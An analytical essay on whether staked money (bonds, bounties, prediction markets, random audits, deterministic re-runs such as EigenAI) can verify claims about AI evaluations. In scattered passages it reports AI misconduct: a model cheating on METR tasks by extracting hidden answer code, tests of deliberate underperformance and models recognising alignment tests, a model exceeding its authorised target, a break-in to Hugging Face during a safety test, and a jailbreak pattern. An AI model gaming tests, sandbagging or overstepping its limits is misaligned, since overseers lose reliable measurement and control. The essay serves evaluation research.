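# Can Staked Economic Incentives Verify Claims about AI Systems?

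## What claims about AI systems need checking, and what does it mean to stake money on them?

An evaluation claim is a statement, based on a test, that a named AI system has a stated property, such as solving 80% of a set of mathematics problems or being unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Developers advertise with these claims, and customers and governments act on them, mostly without being able to repeat the test. One proposed remedy is staking, in which someone deposits money in support of a claim, or bets against it, and loses the money if they turn out to be wrong. The methods and the experience with them come mainly from software security, betting markets and blockchain systems.

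OpenAI launched its flagship model on 3 September 2026 with the post *GPT-6 Astra*, which put the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, made up of small unfamiliar games whose rules an AI agent has to work out by playing. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation builds the benchmark and runs the official tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, for the same model on its semi-private games.

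The two numbers differ because of the harness, the software around a model, and neither is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the harness sets which tools the model can use and what information it retains between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed, such as preserving the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compressing long conversations. OpenAI nearly tripled an older model's score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, by switching on two such settings.

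Most readers could not have checked the 99.9% on launch day, because only a limited set of organisations could use the model. OpenAI promised wider access within days, but the games stay hidden because developers could otherwise train on them. ARC Prize's own runs cost $26,000 on the Standard harness and $19,000 on the other. OpenAI mentioned its choice of harness only in a footnote to Astra's figure. The 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the same row has no such footnote, so the row seems to compare systems under different conditions.

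Who pays the tester also matters. ARC Prize takes donations from five AI labs and states that they have no influence on scores. OpenAI has closer ties to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI runs. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had announced the partnership without making the access and ownership terms clear. For an earlier version of the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and Epoch held back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of those were among the 20 it could not have trained on. This is mildly reassuring, but eight problems is a small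 sample.

ARC Prize announced a certification programme, ARC Prize Verified, in November 2025 because self-reported scores differed too much in data and prompting to compare. Under the programme, the foundation recognises only scores from its own runs on hidden tasks, lists them on its leaderboard with a badge, and has a panel of outside academics audit the procedure. This makes scores easier to compare, but readers still cannot check them and must now trust ARC Prize instead of OpenAI. The programme's published terms put no deposit at risk if a verified score is wrong.

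### Who does the checking in 2026

At an online workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies write their own tests and "grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Two years later, outside testers have become a regular part of the big developers' releases, but the developers largely set the terms.

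METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. METR (2026) reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight because OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information. Other testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a new model, through a connection that capped their usage. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side," according to former METR researcher Lawrence Chan.

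In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test, and the debate shifted to testing inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders employee-like access.

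In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-level access for a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much less access. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

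In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

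The law requires little of this. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. In the United States, the companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they choose which ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that could withstand deception, and concludes that even the best current assessments fall short of what is normal in older industries.

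One of Anthropic's conditions is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which removes a financial reason to report good news. Staking schemes go further and try to give evaluators a financial reason to report correctly.

### Four ways to put money behind a claim

A bounty is a reward that a sponsor, usually the developer, promises to anyone who demonstrates something the sponsor has specified, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The sponsor pays once a judge accepts the demonstration. A bounty hunter who finds nothing loses time but no deposit. Software companies routinely run bounty programmes. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) reports that Google alone paid out $12 million in one year, but that people who found AI flaws outside conventional software security earned hardly anything.

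A bond gives the person who makes a claim something to lose. Suppose an evaluator publishes a score of 80% and deposits $10,000 with it. For a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, anyone may dispute the score by also depositing money. If nobody does, the claim stands and the evaluator gets the bond back, which is called optimistic verification. If someone disputes the score, an adjudicator decides who is right. The loser forfeits some or all of their deposit (slashing), and the winner receives a share of it. The right size for the bond depends on how much the evaluator could gain by lying and how likely they are to be caught.

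A token-curated registry applies the same idea to a list, such as a list of evaluations that readers can rely on. To propose an entry, an applicant deposits tokens, which are tradable digital assets that the registry issues. If a challenger matches the deposit, the token holders vote on the entry, with votes weighted in proportion to their holdings. The winning side and the holders who voted with the majority split the losing side's deposit. In theory, holders also have a longer-term incentive to keep the list trustworthy, because that should make the token more valuable.

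In a prediction market, the evaluator need not take part. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who buys at 70 cents gains 30 cents if the event happens and loses 70 if it doesn't, so he should buy only if he thinks the chance is above 70%. This is why people read the price as a probability. When the market settles, money passes between traders according to a published figure or page called the settlement source. Whether a contract pays can depend heavily on its wording. For example, a contract on whether Astra would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have paid under one harness and not the other.

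All four need an oracle, a procedure that establishes what happened and therefore who gets the money. A computer can establish this for some claims, but there are others whose answer nobody knows or ever will.

### Five kinds of claim

The easiest claims to settle are those that anyone can check by repeating a computation. In FrontierMath, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, and Epoch AI gives that function 30 seconds to run on ordinary hardware. If someone publishes such a function and claims that it returns a certain number, any reader can run it to find out whether it does.

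When a claim is a score under a stated protocol, a second honest run will often give a different number. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier through its web app and six on Epoch's own set-up, but not the same six. The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra on the current version of that tier, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41 private problems. Treating those 41 as a sample from a larger pool of similar problems gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 87% to 99.6%. Anyone who wants to penalise false scores therefore has to decide first how far a re-run may differ from the original before the original counts as false.

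Existence claims state that a model has some flaw or ability, and one good example proves them. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content across all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. Another tester with the same access could try the pattern again. If the developer has fixed the flaw by then, the outcome of a dispute would depend on the records of the first attempt.

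The reverse statement, that a model cannot do something or lacks some flaw, is an absence claim, which no finite number of tests can prove. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one evaluation, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, *n* independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials are therefore still compatible with misbehaviour in 1% of cases, and they cover only situations like those tested.

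A claim that an AI system can't do something may also be wrong because the tester didn't try hard enough. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators in this position call their result a lower bound.

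The remaining claims are about future or unobserved behaviour, such as the claim that a model will not undermine its developer's controls while it works inside the company. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it took the situation for an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison samples. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. A forecast that a company's next model will top a leaderboard in March also belongs in this group, although everyone will learn the answer on a known date.

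### Three things to verify

For any of these claims, a checker can ask whether the evaluator ran the test with the stated model, questions and settings. That is a separate question from whether the result is accurate. An evaluator could follow FrontierMath's protocol exactly and still publish a wrong score before June 2026, when Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

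The hardest thing to verify is that the test measures the property in the claim. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

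These numbers come from the same runs, and the arithmetic may well be right in all of them. An evaluator who posted a bond on "11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure" would be vouching for the runs and the arithmetic. Unless its terms said so, the bond would not cover the further claim that GPT-5.6 Sol can do a day's software work unaided.

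## How large must a bond be before honest reporting pays?

Suppose an evaluator can gain an amount *G* by publishing a score that it knows to be false. If the lie survives, the evaluator keeps the gain and gets its bond back. With probability *d* someone exposes the lie, and then the evaluator gains nothing and loses the bond, *S*. On average the lie is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*. An evaluator who cares only about money will therefore report honestly if

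*S* > *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

The required bond is very sensitive to *d*. If *G* is $1 million and nine in ten lies are discovered, a bond of about $111,000 is enough. If half are discovered, the bond has to be $1 million, and if only one in twenty is, it has to be $19 million.

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when its expected value to them exceeds that of their other options. He also assumes that offenders keep the proceeds even if they are convicted. That may be the more realistic assumption for an evaluator too, since a developer could pay for a good report in advance. The bond then has to exceed *G*/*d*, which is $20 million when one lie in twenty is detected and $1.1 million when nine in ten are. The $1.1 million is ten times the earlier figure for the same detection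 rate.

Becker's model also explains why large bonds are attractive. Policing costs money, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and save on police without any increase in crime. Taken to its limit, this argument leads to very rare checks and enormous penalties. That approach seems to suit AI evaluation, where a check may cost tens of thousands of dollars and a bond that nobody forfeits costs only the interest.

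Becker noted, however, that in state data on seven felonies, the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of the punishment. He suggested that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. An adjudicator who has to take $19 million from a small non-profit over a disputed score might also hesitate, which would lower *d* and require a still larger bond.

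### What an evaluator can gain and what it can lose

At a minimum, *G* includes the cost of the work that a dishonest evaluator skips. ARC Prize's run of Astra on its Standard harness cost $26,000, so an evaluator who made up the score would save that much and keep the savings even if caught. If one made-up score in twenty is exposed, offsetting these savings alone requires a bond of $520,000.

*Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo, 2026) derives a similar condition for networks that pay strangers to run AI models. A cheat's gain is the computing cost he avoids minus the pay he loses because his output is worse. The required bond is that gain divided by both the probability of a successful challenge and the share of the bond he forfeits. If the rules took only half the bond, the required $520,000 would double. The paper also points out that weak verification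 raises the required bond, which makes it harder for honest people to take part.

*G* also includes whatever the developer would pay for a favourable report, which can be far more than the evaluator's fee. If a clean safety report brings a launch forward by a month, it is worth up to a month's profit to the developer. The payment could be the prospect of further contracts, which need not look like a bribe. Nobody outside the two organisations can observe how much the developer would pay, so whoever sets the bond has to guess.

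There is also a limit to what an evaluator can lose. The basic condition can be rearranged to give the detection rate that a bond of a given size requires:

*d* > *G*/(*G* + *S*).

An evaluator with only $500,000 cannot post a larger bond from its own money. If it could gain $1 million by lying, it will report honestly only when more than two-thirds of lies are detected. A $19 million contractual penalty wouldn't help, since the evaluator would go bankrupt before paying it in full. Having the developer post the bond wouldn't help either, because the evaluator would be risking someone else's money. An established evaluator also risks losing the future fees it would earn if clients still trusted it, and these count towards *S*. A newcomer, or a firm that is about to close, has much less to lose.

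### Who has a reason to check?

The calculation so far treats *d* as fixed. In a scheme that relies on challengers, *d* depends on how often someone checks, and people will check only if it pays. Game theorists call this the inspection game.

The simplest version has one evaluator and one checker. The checker can repeat the evaluation at a cost *c*. A check always exposes a lie, and the checker then earns a reward *R*. If the report was honest, the checker earns nothing and loses *c*. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

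If the evaluator always told the truth, the checker would stop checking and lying would become safe, but if the evaluator always lied, the checker would always check and lying would no longer pay. The game is therefore stable only when both sides choose at random, in proportions that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. This is called a mixed equilibrium. If a share *q* of reports is false, a check earns *qR* − *c* on average, so the checker is indifferent when *q* = *c*/*R*. If the checker checks a share *a* of reports, lying earns (1 − *a*)*G* − *aS* on average, so the evaluator is indifferent when *a* = *G*/(*G* + *S*).

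The formula for the share of reports that are false doesn't include the bond. Suppose again that *G* is $1 million, a check costs $20,000 and a successful challenge earns $100,000. One report in five is then false, whatever the size of the bond. Raising the bond from $250,000 to $4 million cuts the share of reports that are checked from 80% to 20%, so the share that are false and unchecked rises from 4% to 16%.

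| Bond | Checker's reward | False reports | Reports checked | False and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $100,000 | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| $4 million | $100,000 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| $250,000 | $125,000 (half the bond) | 16% | 80% | 3.2% |
| $4 million | $2 million (half the bond) | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew the same conclusion about criminals and the police. Under a wide range of conditions, a harsher penalty leaves crime unchanged in equilibrium and makes enforcement less frequent, so a government that wants less crime has to change the police's payoffs. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, got the same result when the two sides had incomplete information and when they had more than two options. According to Spengler, Tsebelis showed that Becker's advice holds only if the offender faces a decision problem rather than an opponent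 who reacts.

The result remains controversial. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats it as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy and claims to resolve it by modelling finite populations. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues that the result is misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent, citing tax evasion as a clear example.

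That objection is a strong one for staking schemes, where the checker's reward normally comes out of the evaluator's bond. If the checker gets half of a $4 million bond, only 1% of reports are false in equilibrium, and 0.8% are both false and unchecked. In this case a larger bond does reduce undetected lies, because it also raises the checker's reward. If a scheme combined a large bond with a small fixed reward for checkers, more reports would be false and fewer would be checked.

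The checker can't receive the whole bond, because a dishonest evaluator who feared exposure could then have an accomplice challenge the report first and get all the money back. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, note that blockchain systems in practice pay the checker only a fraction and burn the rest, so nobody gets it. If the checker's share is half, an evaluator with an accomplice loses only half the bond, so a $4 million bond may deter no better than a $2 million bond lost in full.

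Mamageishvili and Felten, of the blockchain company Offchain Labs, analyse systems that accept a batch of transactions unless someone challenges it. In their model, a checker who misses a false claim also loses a deposit, *L*. This lowers the share of false claims to *c*/(*R* + *L*), where *R* is both the claimant's deposit and the checker's reward. In the example above, a $100,000 penalty for missing a false report would reduce the share of false reports from 20% to 10%. The penalty works only if someone eventually discovers the false report. That happens on a blockchain because the thief takes the money, but an inflated safety score might never be discovered.

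Mamageishvili and Felten find that a larger deposit can make undetected lies slightly more common, even when the reward grows with the deposit. This happens when the deposit is below √(*GL*), where *G* is the amount an attacker could steal and *L* is the amount a checker stands to lose. In their worked example, *G* is $1 billion and *L* is $100,000, so the threshold is $10 million. They assume a deposit of $1 million. Raising it to $10 million would increase the probability of an undetected false claim by about 8%, though the probability would still be around one in a billion.

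All of these numbers rest on strong assumptions: both sides know the amounts at stake and care about nothing else, checks never miss a lie, and the adjudicator never makes a mistake. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than their model, because some participants are altruistic or value their reputation. Evaluators also differ in how tempted they are to lie, so the 20% is not a forecast of how many AI evaluations would be false. A more robust finding is that people stop checking when lies are rare, unless someone pays for the checks in another way.

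### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain researchers encountered this problem in practice, and in 2015 Loi Luu and colleagues named it the verifier's dilemma. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) retells their argument. Miners are computer operators who race to add the next block of transactions to the chain. They are also supposed to check one another's blocks, but this earns them nothing and slows them down. A miner who expects the other blocks to be valid gains time by skipping the check. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin chain that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

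*It Takes Two* (2024) and *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which deals with checking whether someone really trained a machine-learning model, later proved the dilemma formally. If a scheme deters all rational cheats, checkers have nothing to find. For any fixed reward, the expected reward therefore falls below the cost of checking once cheating is rare enough. If each check costs $20,000, a scheme designed to hold false reports to one in a thousand would have to pay checkers $20 million for each one they found.

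Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. *Flow* (2019), a design paper for a blockchain of that name, observes that additional verifiers do not help because verifiers are tempted to approve results without looking, even when nobody is colluding. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, adding checkers makes false claims more common and does not change the probability that at least one person checks. Each checker expects to share the reward and relies partly on the others.

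A scheme could tolerate some lies. An equilibrium with 1% of reports false might be better than the present situation, in which nobody knows the figure. But a reader learns little just from seeing that a report has survived its challenge period, because it may be that nobody checked it.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, a system in which people pay strangers to carry out computations. They rejected a fee for each check because it gives checkers no reason to be careful. A reward for each error doesn't work either if checkers expect to find none. So about once in every thousand tasks, at random, TrueBit pays the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot.

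Planted errors make checking worthwhile even if everybody is honest, but someone has to fund the jackpots for finding them. If a check costs $20,000 and one report in a thousand contains a planted error, the jackpot has to be at least $20 million. With one in twenty, it could be $400,000. The average cost per report is $20,000 in both cases, because the jackpots have to cover all the checks that find nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that users would pay a surcharge of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, partly to ensure that at least one checker always turns up. For a $20,000 evaluation, that would be $100,000 to $1 million.

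Jackpots also create a new way to cheat. Teutsch and Reitwießner give an example with a deposit of 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and an expected jackpot of 1,000 ether. Someone who submitted a bogus answer and then challenged it himself would make about 990 ether without doing anything useful, so the deposit must exceed the expected jackpot.

A further difficulty in AI evaluation is that a planted false score would mislead real customers until somebody withdrew it. A sponsor could avoid this by testing the evaluators instead, for instance by sending them, under a false name, a model whose score it already knows.

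Random audits are a simpler remedy. The scheme picks some reports at random and pays someone a fixed fee to repeat those evaluations, so the checker's pay no longer depends on finding lies. In the earlier example, with a bond of $4 million, committing auditors to check slightly more than 20% of reports makes lying unprofitable and costs about $4,000 per report. The same frequency of checking left a fifth of reports false in the inspection game, but these auditors keep checking when lies become rare.

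Commitment also makes the bond useful again. With a bond of $250,000, the auditors would have to check more than 80% of reports, at about $16,000 per report. Becker's trade-off between the size and the probability of a penalty therefore applies here, but Mamageishvili and Felten point out that people who lock up money have to be compensated for the return they could earn elsewhere. At 5% a year, locking up $4 million for two weeks costs about $7,700. Keeping the bond in place for a year, in case a flaw came out late, would cost $200,000.

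*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) applies random audits to networks in which strangers run AI models for a fee. A server in such a network might secretly run a smaller model to save money. A server that skips the work saves the cost of doing it, but loses both its fee and its bond if an independent second server repeats the job. Honesty therefore pays if the probability of a second run exceeds the cost of the work divided by the sum of the fee and the bond, with an adjustment for the chance that the cheat also owns the second server.

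If an evaluation costs $20,000 and pays a fee of $30,000, the bond is $250,000, and the cheat controls a tenth of all servers, the probability of a check would have to be about 8%. This assumes that dishonest servers never produce the same wrong answer unless they collude, that arbitration is always correct, and that the cheat gains only the fee. If a developer also offered a $1 million bribe, the required probability would rise to about 89%.

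Checkers can be tested at much lower cost when their work produces data that only someone who had done the computation would possess. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes picking checkers at random and demanding such data. In its model, penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds are enough to keep checkers attentive. The test works because a blockchain computation has one exact result, which most AI evaluations lack.

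The best field evidence on random audits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Under the rules, dishonest auditors could lose their licence, but a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements it was supposed to contain. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to half of the plants and paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

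Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by 80%, and plants under the reform also polluted less. The drop in false reports held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it did not come from hiring better auditors.

This is encouraging, because a second pollution reading is much like a second run of a benchmark. But the auditors posted no bonds, and the researchers introduced all parts of the reform together, so the experiment can't show how much the repeat readings helped on their own. Random assignment and central payment also removed much of the auditors' reason to please the plants, which here means a smaller *G*. The old system perhaps offers a clearer lesson, since it combined severe penalties on paper with very little checking.

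### When honest evaluators lose their bonds

Barbaccia and colleagues assume that nobody ever successfully challenges an honest result. This is unrealistic for AI evaluations. If the adjudicator wrongly slashes an honest evaluator's bond *S* with probability *f*, the evaluator loses *fS* on average and has to charge that much more. With a $4 million bond, an error rate of 1% adds $40,000 to the price of each report. A large company might accept this expense, but a non-profit with $5 million in the bank would be risking most of its assets on every report. Large bonds therefore drive out honest evaluators with little money, but not rich ones that expect to get away with lying.

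Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer guarantees the return of the bond. The condition becomes

*S* > *G*(1 − *d*)/(*d* − *f*).

If adjudicators slash honest evaluators as often as dishonest ones, no bond is large enough to make honest reporting pay. Adjudicators also discourage challengers when they reject correct challenges. If they reject one in ten, and the challenger loses a $100,000 bond each time, the share of false reports in the first example rises from 20% to 25%.

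Much of *f* comes from chance. A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. If a checker draws another 200 questions from the same pool, the difference between two honest scores has a standard error of 4 points. A rule that slashes the evaluator whenever the scores differ by more than 5 points would therefore slash an honest evaluator in about 21% of re-runs. Widening the tolerance to 10 points lowers this to 1.2%, but an evaluator who adds 5 points to its real score would then escape slashing about nine times in ten. Even if a checker re-ran every evaluation, deterring that lie would require a bond of about $9.6 million when *G* is $1 million, and wrongful slashing would add about $119,000 to an honest evaluator's fee.

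A longer test helps far more than a larger bond. With 2,000 questions and a tolerance of 3 points, a re-run would catch the same 5-point lie 94% of the time, and an honest evaluator would be wrongly punished 1.8% of the time. The bond could be as small as $62,000, and wrongful slashing would add about $1,100 to the fee. Re-running the original questions would also reduce the noise, since only the randomness in the model's answers would remain, but it wouldn't reveal whether the evaluator had picked unusually easy ones.

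For a bond to make honest reporting pay, the following conditions have to hold:

1. The bond exceeds *G*(1 − *d*)/(*d* − *f*), where *G* includes skipped work, bribes and the hope of future contracts. If the evaluator keeps its gain after exposure, the bond has to be larger still.
2. The evaluator can afford the bond and is risking its own money.
3. Someone other than the evaluator has enough access to repeat the test, at a cost that the scheme can cover.
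4. Checking pays even when almost every report is honest, because the scheme plants errors or funds random audits whatever they find.
5. An evaluator cannot recover most of its bond by having an accomplice challenge it.
6. The adjudicator can tell a false claim from a true one, and bribing the adjudicator costs more than it gains.
7. The rules state in advance how far a re-run may differ from the original, and the test is long enough that honest evaluators rarely fall outside that range.
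8. The evaluator's fee covers the remaining risk of wrongful slashing and the cost of locking up the bond.

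## Can a bond secure a result that others can re-run?

A bond is most likely to work for the narrowest evaluation claim, which is that a named model produced certain outputs from certain inputs. If a re-run has to match the original exactly, anyone who has the model can expose a false answer, and an honest evaluator doesn't risk losing its bond because of sampling noise.

EigenAI, a service that runs AI models for paying customers, tries to enforce such claims with bonds. The money comes from EigenLayer, a system in which people who have already staked ether to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge it again to back other services. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe the procedure:

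1. The customer signs a request that fixes everything that could affect the answer: the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the prompt and the seed (the number that determines the model's random choices).
2. An operator with a stake in the system runs the model. It publishes the request and the answer in encrypted form, together with a signed receipt that contains their hashes, short fingerprints that would change if anyone altered the text.
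3. For a fixed period, anyone may dispute the answer. A sceptic can also ask a few randomly chosen verifiers for a "light audit", which is cheap but can't lead to slashing.
4. After a formal challenge, the system draws a committee of verifiers, whose chances of selection depend on their stakes. Each member re-runs the request inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip, so that nobody has to see the customer's data.
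5. Each member compares its own answer with the published one, byte by byte, and votes. If at least two-thirds of the committee find a match, the answer stands.
6. Otherwise the operator loses its stake. The challenger and the verifiers receive shares of it, which EigenLayer's governance sets.

An evaluator could send a whole benchmark through this system, one question at a time. A challenger could then dispute a single answer, which costs much less than repeating the test.

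Under the voting rule, an operator loses its stake if 60% of the committee reproduce its answer and 40% don't, even though its answer becomes the official one. Verifiers who hold just over a third of the votes could therefore profit from rejecting correct answers. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two-thirds of the stake is honest, but this leaves no margin for an unlucky draw of the committee. If exactly two-thirds were honest, a random committee of 30 would have too few honest members to protect the operator about 42% of the time.

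They also assume that someone will check. Under their payoff formula, cheating is unprofitable once the probability of a challenge exceeds *G*/(*G* + *S*), the condition from the previous section, but the caption of their payoff diagram gives *G*/*S*. With a gain *G* of $1 million and a stake *S* of $4 million, the thresholds are 20% and 25%. They claim that cheating loses money "for any reasonable challenge probability" but don't show that the actual probability would be reasonable. They suggest paying for light audits out of usage fees but don't give a rate for them.

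### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing answers byte by byte works only if honestly run machines give identical answers, and they usually don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. A computer that kept three significant digits would get 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4).

GPUs keep more digits, but they split long sums among many parallel threads and add up the parts in whatever order is fastest. That order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. Changing the order usually changes the total only slightly. But when two candidate words have almost the same score, even a slight change can affect which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

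EigenAI makes a model's output deterministic by using its own GPU code with a fixed order of additions, pinning the software versions and requiring operators and verifiers to use the same type of GPU. Alves and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. Varying the number of simultaneous requests by 20% made no difference, nor did running other jobs in the background. Outputs from an H100 never matched those from an older A100. These measures slowed the model by only about 1.8%.

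The 10,000 clean runs are good evidence that exact re-runs are feasible on identical chips. They don't show that honest operators are perfectly safe, because they are still compatible with a mismatch in 0.03% of cases. During testing, faulty memory changed some outputs until the team switched on error correction. The paper also says it measures the cost of light audits and full challenges, but it reports no figures for either.

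Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised machine learning, wants results to match exactly across different chips. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library of operations that adds numbers in the same order on every supported GPU. RepOps slows models much more than EigenAI's approach does. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about twice as long to answer on an A100, and a 1-billion-parameter model took more than three times as long on the weaker T4. The version in the paper also requires 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. An 80-gigabyte GPU can hold at most 20 billion parameters in that format, far fewer than the largest open models have.

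The slowdown may be avoidable. According to MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier can predict a GPU's rounding and reproduce it in a software simulation. MIRI, a non-profit, developed the method for international agreements on AI, where a verifier needs to know what is running on someone else's chips.

### Accepting answers that are close enough

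The alternative is to tolerate small differences. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for Gaia, a network in which individuals run open models on their own computers and offer them to the public. Cheats would be found by comparing each machine's answers with those of other machines that claim to run the same model.

Researchers asked three open models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and converted every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. They then compared the distance between two models' average answers with the scatter among one model's own answers. On average, the distances were 32 to 65 times the largest scatter.

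That ratio probably makes the method look better than it is. In the paper's formulas, the distance adds up differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average for a single number. On a common scale, the largest scatter is about 0.24, more than the distance of 0.16 between the two models from Google's Gemma family. Averaging 25 answers reduces the scatter to about 0.05, so the averages should still separate the models, but a single answer may not.

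The experiment also did not test the most tempting kind of cheating, running a compressed version of the right model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that models from one family are harder to tell apart, and that changes in hardware, load or model version need further research. Their method finds outliers, so it also needs most of the machines to be honest. Validators poll the machines in 12-hour rounds, and Gaia may suspend an outlier or slash its stake, but it has not yet settled the rules. Slashing seems much harder to defend for an unusual answer than for a wrong byte, so a statistical test looks better suited to choosing which machines to examine more closely.

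### Who does the second run?

Proof of Sampling, the random-audit scheme of Zhang and Wang, re-runs some results at random, whereas EigenAI re-runs a result only after somebody complains. A customer sends a question to a randomly chosen server. With probability *p*, the protocol picks another server to answer the same question, and the customer compares the hashes of the two answers. If they match, both servers get paid and the customer gets part of the base fee back. If they differ, all the servers in the network vote on who cheated, and a verdict needs two-thirds of them to agree.

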